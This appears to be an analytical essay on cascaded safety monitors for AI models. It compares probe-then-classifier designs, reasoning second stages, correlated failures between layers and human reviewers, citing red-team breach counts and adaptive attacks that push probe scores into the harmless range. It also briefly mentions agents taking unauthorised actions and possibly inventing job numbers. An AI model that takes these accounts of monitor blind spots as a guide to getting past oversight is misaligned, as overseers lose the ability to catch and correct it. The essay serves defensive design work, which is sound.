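Their first cascade started with a classifier about a third the size of the slow one and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the cascade should cost 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as running the slow classifier on all traffic, with the first stage accounting for 77% of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share.

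The final version starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe is almost free. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system decides on a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic. Compute use relative to the slow classifier therefore falls from 0.43 to about 0.055. This roughly eightfold reduction again matches the reported saving. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to Claude Opus 4's compute use.

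In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Red-team attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
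| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is far more certain than the gain in robustness. If each attempt were equally likely to breach the first and last systems, chance alone would still produce a result at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The team also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between campaigns. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

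Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt version of the old system in the table. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it measures from the 0.38% refusal rate in the original paper. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These figures count all refused traffic, so wrongful refusals are at most this common.

None of these classifiers produces written reasoning. The second stage is slower because it is a separate, larger model, so the results support escalating inputs to it but don't show that deliberation helps.

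### A second stage that reasons

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that judges risky actions before Claude Code, the company's programming agent, carries them out. In the first stage, the classifier decides in a single token whether to block the action, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it chooses to block, the same model rereads the same material and reasons before it makes the final decision.

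| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the real unauthorised actions that the first stage had flagged, and 4% of the simulated leaks. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 examples. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as permitted by the user.

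Reasoning may not have caused all the extra misses, because the second stage also lacked the instruction to lean towards blocking. But the misses show that a slow check in this position can only release what the filter has flagged, so its benefit has to come from reducing false alarms or allowing a more sensitive filter.

That benefit can be large. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would raise about 85 false alarms for each dangerous action, while the full pipeline would raise four.

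For ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, OpenAI gave a fast classifier the easier task of deciding only whether a conversation concerns biology. A reasoning model then decides whether the content is dangerous. The classifier caught 96.0% of biology-related content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a much harder set, which included attacks that had fooled an earlier version. Multiplying the two rates gives about 80%, but this figure is only illustrative because the tests used different material and the first included no attempts to disguise the topic.

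### Confident mistakes never reach the second stage

The cascades described so far escalate whatever looks harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that instead escalates prompts its probe is unsure about. The system passes prompts with very low probe scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends only those in between to a language model.

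A probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The probe and Flash evidently made different mistakes, and each could classify the cases it handled well.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes how a wider middle band uses more compute but misses less. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) argues against using uncertainty to decide when to call the slow model, because the slow model may be no better on the items where the probe is uncertain. It trains a second probe to predict whether the slow model would improve the verdict, and this did better than using uncertainty over much of the range of budgets.

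All these rules share a weakness with recurrent networks that stop once they are confident. If an attack makes the filter score an input as harmless with high confidence, the slower check never runs.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at the chosen threshold it blocked none of the prompts that an adaptive attacker had optimised, because the attack moved their scores into the harmless range. A cascade with this probe as its first stage would have caught none of those prompts, however good the slow check was.

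Anthropic maintains that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. This claim and the Vicuna result can both be true, because Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a much larger model and was trained on examples that included jailbreaks, while the Vicuna probe read one layer. But the Vicuna result is a reason to test each probe against an attacker who targets it, rather than assume that reading activations makes it robust.

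### When two layers miss the same attack

People often justify several layers of defence by multiplying their miss rates. This is valid only if any layer can block an item by itself. Suppose a filter misses 30% of attacks, a slow check misses 5%, and both examine every item. If their errors are independent, only 1.5% of attacks get past both. If the slow check misses only attacks that the filter also misses, 5% get through. In a cascade where the slow check must confirm the filter's flags, the same two components catch between 65% and 70% of attacks, however their errors overlap. The filter's miss rate therefore matters much more in the cascade than how much the two components' errors overlap.

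Shared failures matter when a service runs its layers side by side, or when it adds a cascade to a model that can also refuse. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed give

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same cases, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two language models used as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to an error correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but combining the rules with one judge reduced the misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

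The rules helped because they work differently from the judges, not because they are more accurate. Someone who knows the rules can easily evade them, and Yang did not test an adaptive attacker. On an unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 52.9% even without an attacker.

Two models can fail together because they share weights or training data. Both stages of Claude Code's classifier use the same model and the same input, so a mistake in the first can recur in the second. Using a second model from another company may not solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

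Filters trained on similar data can still score inputs differently. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe and their external classifiers on the same kinds of examples, yet the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The type of input seems to matter as well as the training data, since the probe reads activations and the external classifiers read text.

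Developers can also withhold information from a stage. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. An instruction planted in a page or file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. However, the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

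Defences will share some failures whatever their design, because some attacks are hard for all of them to stop. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and could not show that any pair's failures were less alike than the results of two runs of the same attack on an undefended model. When they accounted for how easily each harmful request succeeded without a defence, the association between failures fell by 71% among pairs that did not include the guard classifier. Yang estimated the share due to difficulty at 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

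### People as the slow check

The evidence so far for using a person as the second stage is discouraging, even though a person shares neither weights nor training data with the filter. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers had to approve an agent's commands while doing coding work. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic classifier blocked 89%.

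People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests habituation rather than a shortage of time. Anthropic ran the study while promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so they may have cared less than real users would.

The people also added little to the classifier. They blocked six of the 116 commands that it missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

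These testers, though, were doing a first-stage job, approving a stream of mostly routine commands. A reviewer behind a filter sees a larger share of dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in 90 of the actions flagged by Claude Code's first stage would be dangerous, compared with about one in six of those flagged by both stages. Reviewers might stay more alert when a sixth of the actions they see are dangerous, though the study did not test this.

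Evidence on time pressure comes from patent offices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. The paper states the limit on careful review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewers' total time. A service with a million exchanges a day that sends 0.05% to people, at ten minutes each, needs about ten full-time reviewers. If it sent them the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, it would need more than 1,100.

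Averages also hide surges in flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a burst of activity by AI agents could produce more flags than reviewers can handle, while the agents keep working. It recommends that companies measure how long people take to review a correct flag and fix the problem. A benchmark may count a flag as a success even if nobody reads it in time to prevent harm. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as catches.

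### Where to spend the next unit of computation

The first stage needs to be robust because the slower check can catch only the attacks that the first stage flags. When Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts, a simple linear probe missed 99% of them, and the improved design they selected missed 3%. At those thresholds, even a perfect slow check behind the linear probe could have caught only 1%. The improved design needed almost no extra compute, since both probes reuse the main model's activations.

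Evidence also supports slower checks. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. In the Gemini study, another model rewrote attacks to disguise them. Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks and the selected probe missed 42%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, so improving probes alone will not be enough.

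A good slow check also makes a more sensitive filter practical. If lowering the filter's threshold raised escalation from 10% to 30% and the share of attacks flagged from 70% to 90%, the cascade in the first example would use 4 units of computation instead of 2 and catch 85.5% of attacks instead of 66.5%. Lowering the threshold is probably the best use of extra computation while attacked items still look somewhat suspicious to the filter. Once an attacker can make them look entirely harmless, as happened with the Vicuna probe, a lower threshold mostly sends more innocent traffic to the slow check, and improving the filter is a better use of resources.

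The slow check can also run on a random sample of what the filter passes. Sampling 1% would add about 0.1 units per item. Someone who got 200 harmful messages past the filter would have about an 85% chance of being caught at least once, if the slow check still detected 95% of the harmful messages it sampled. OpenAI expects anyone seeking help with a biological weapon to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, and it has experts review suspicious accounts as well as single messages. Sampling suits that kind of threat, but it offers almost no protection when one message is enough to cause harm.
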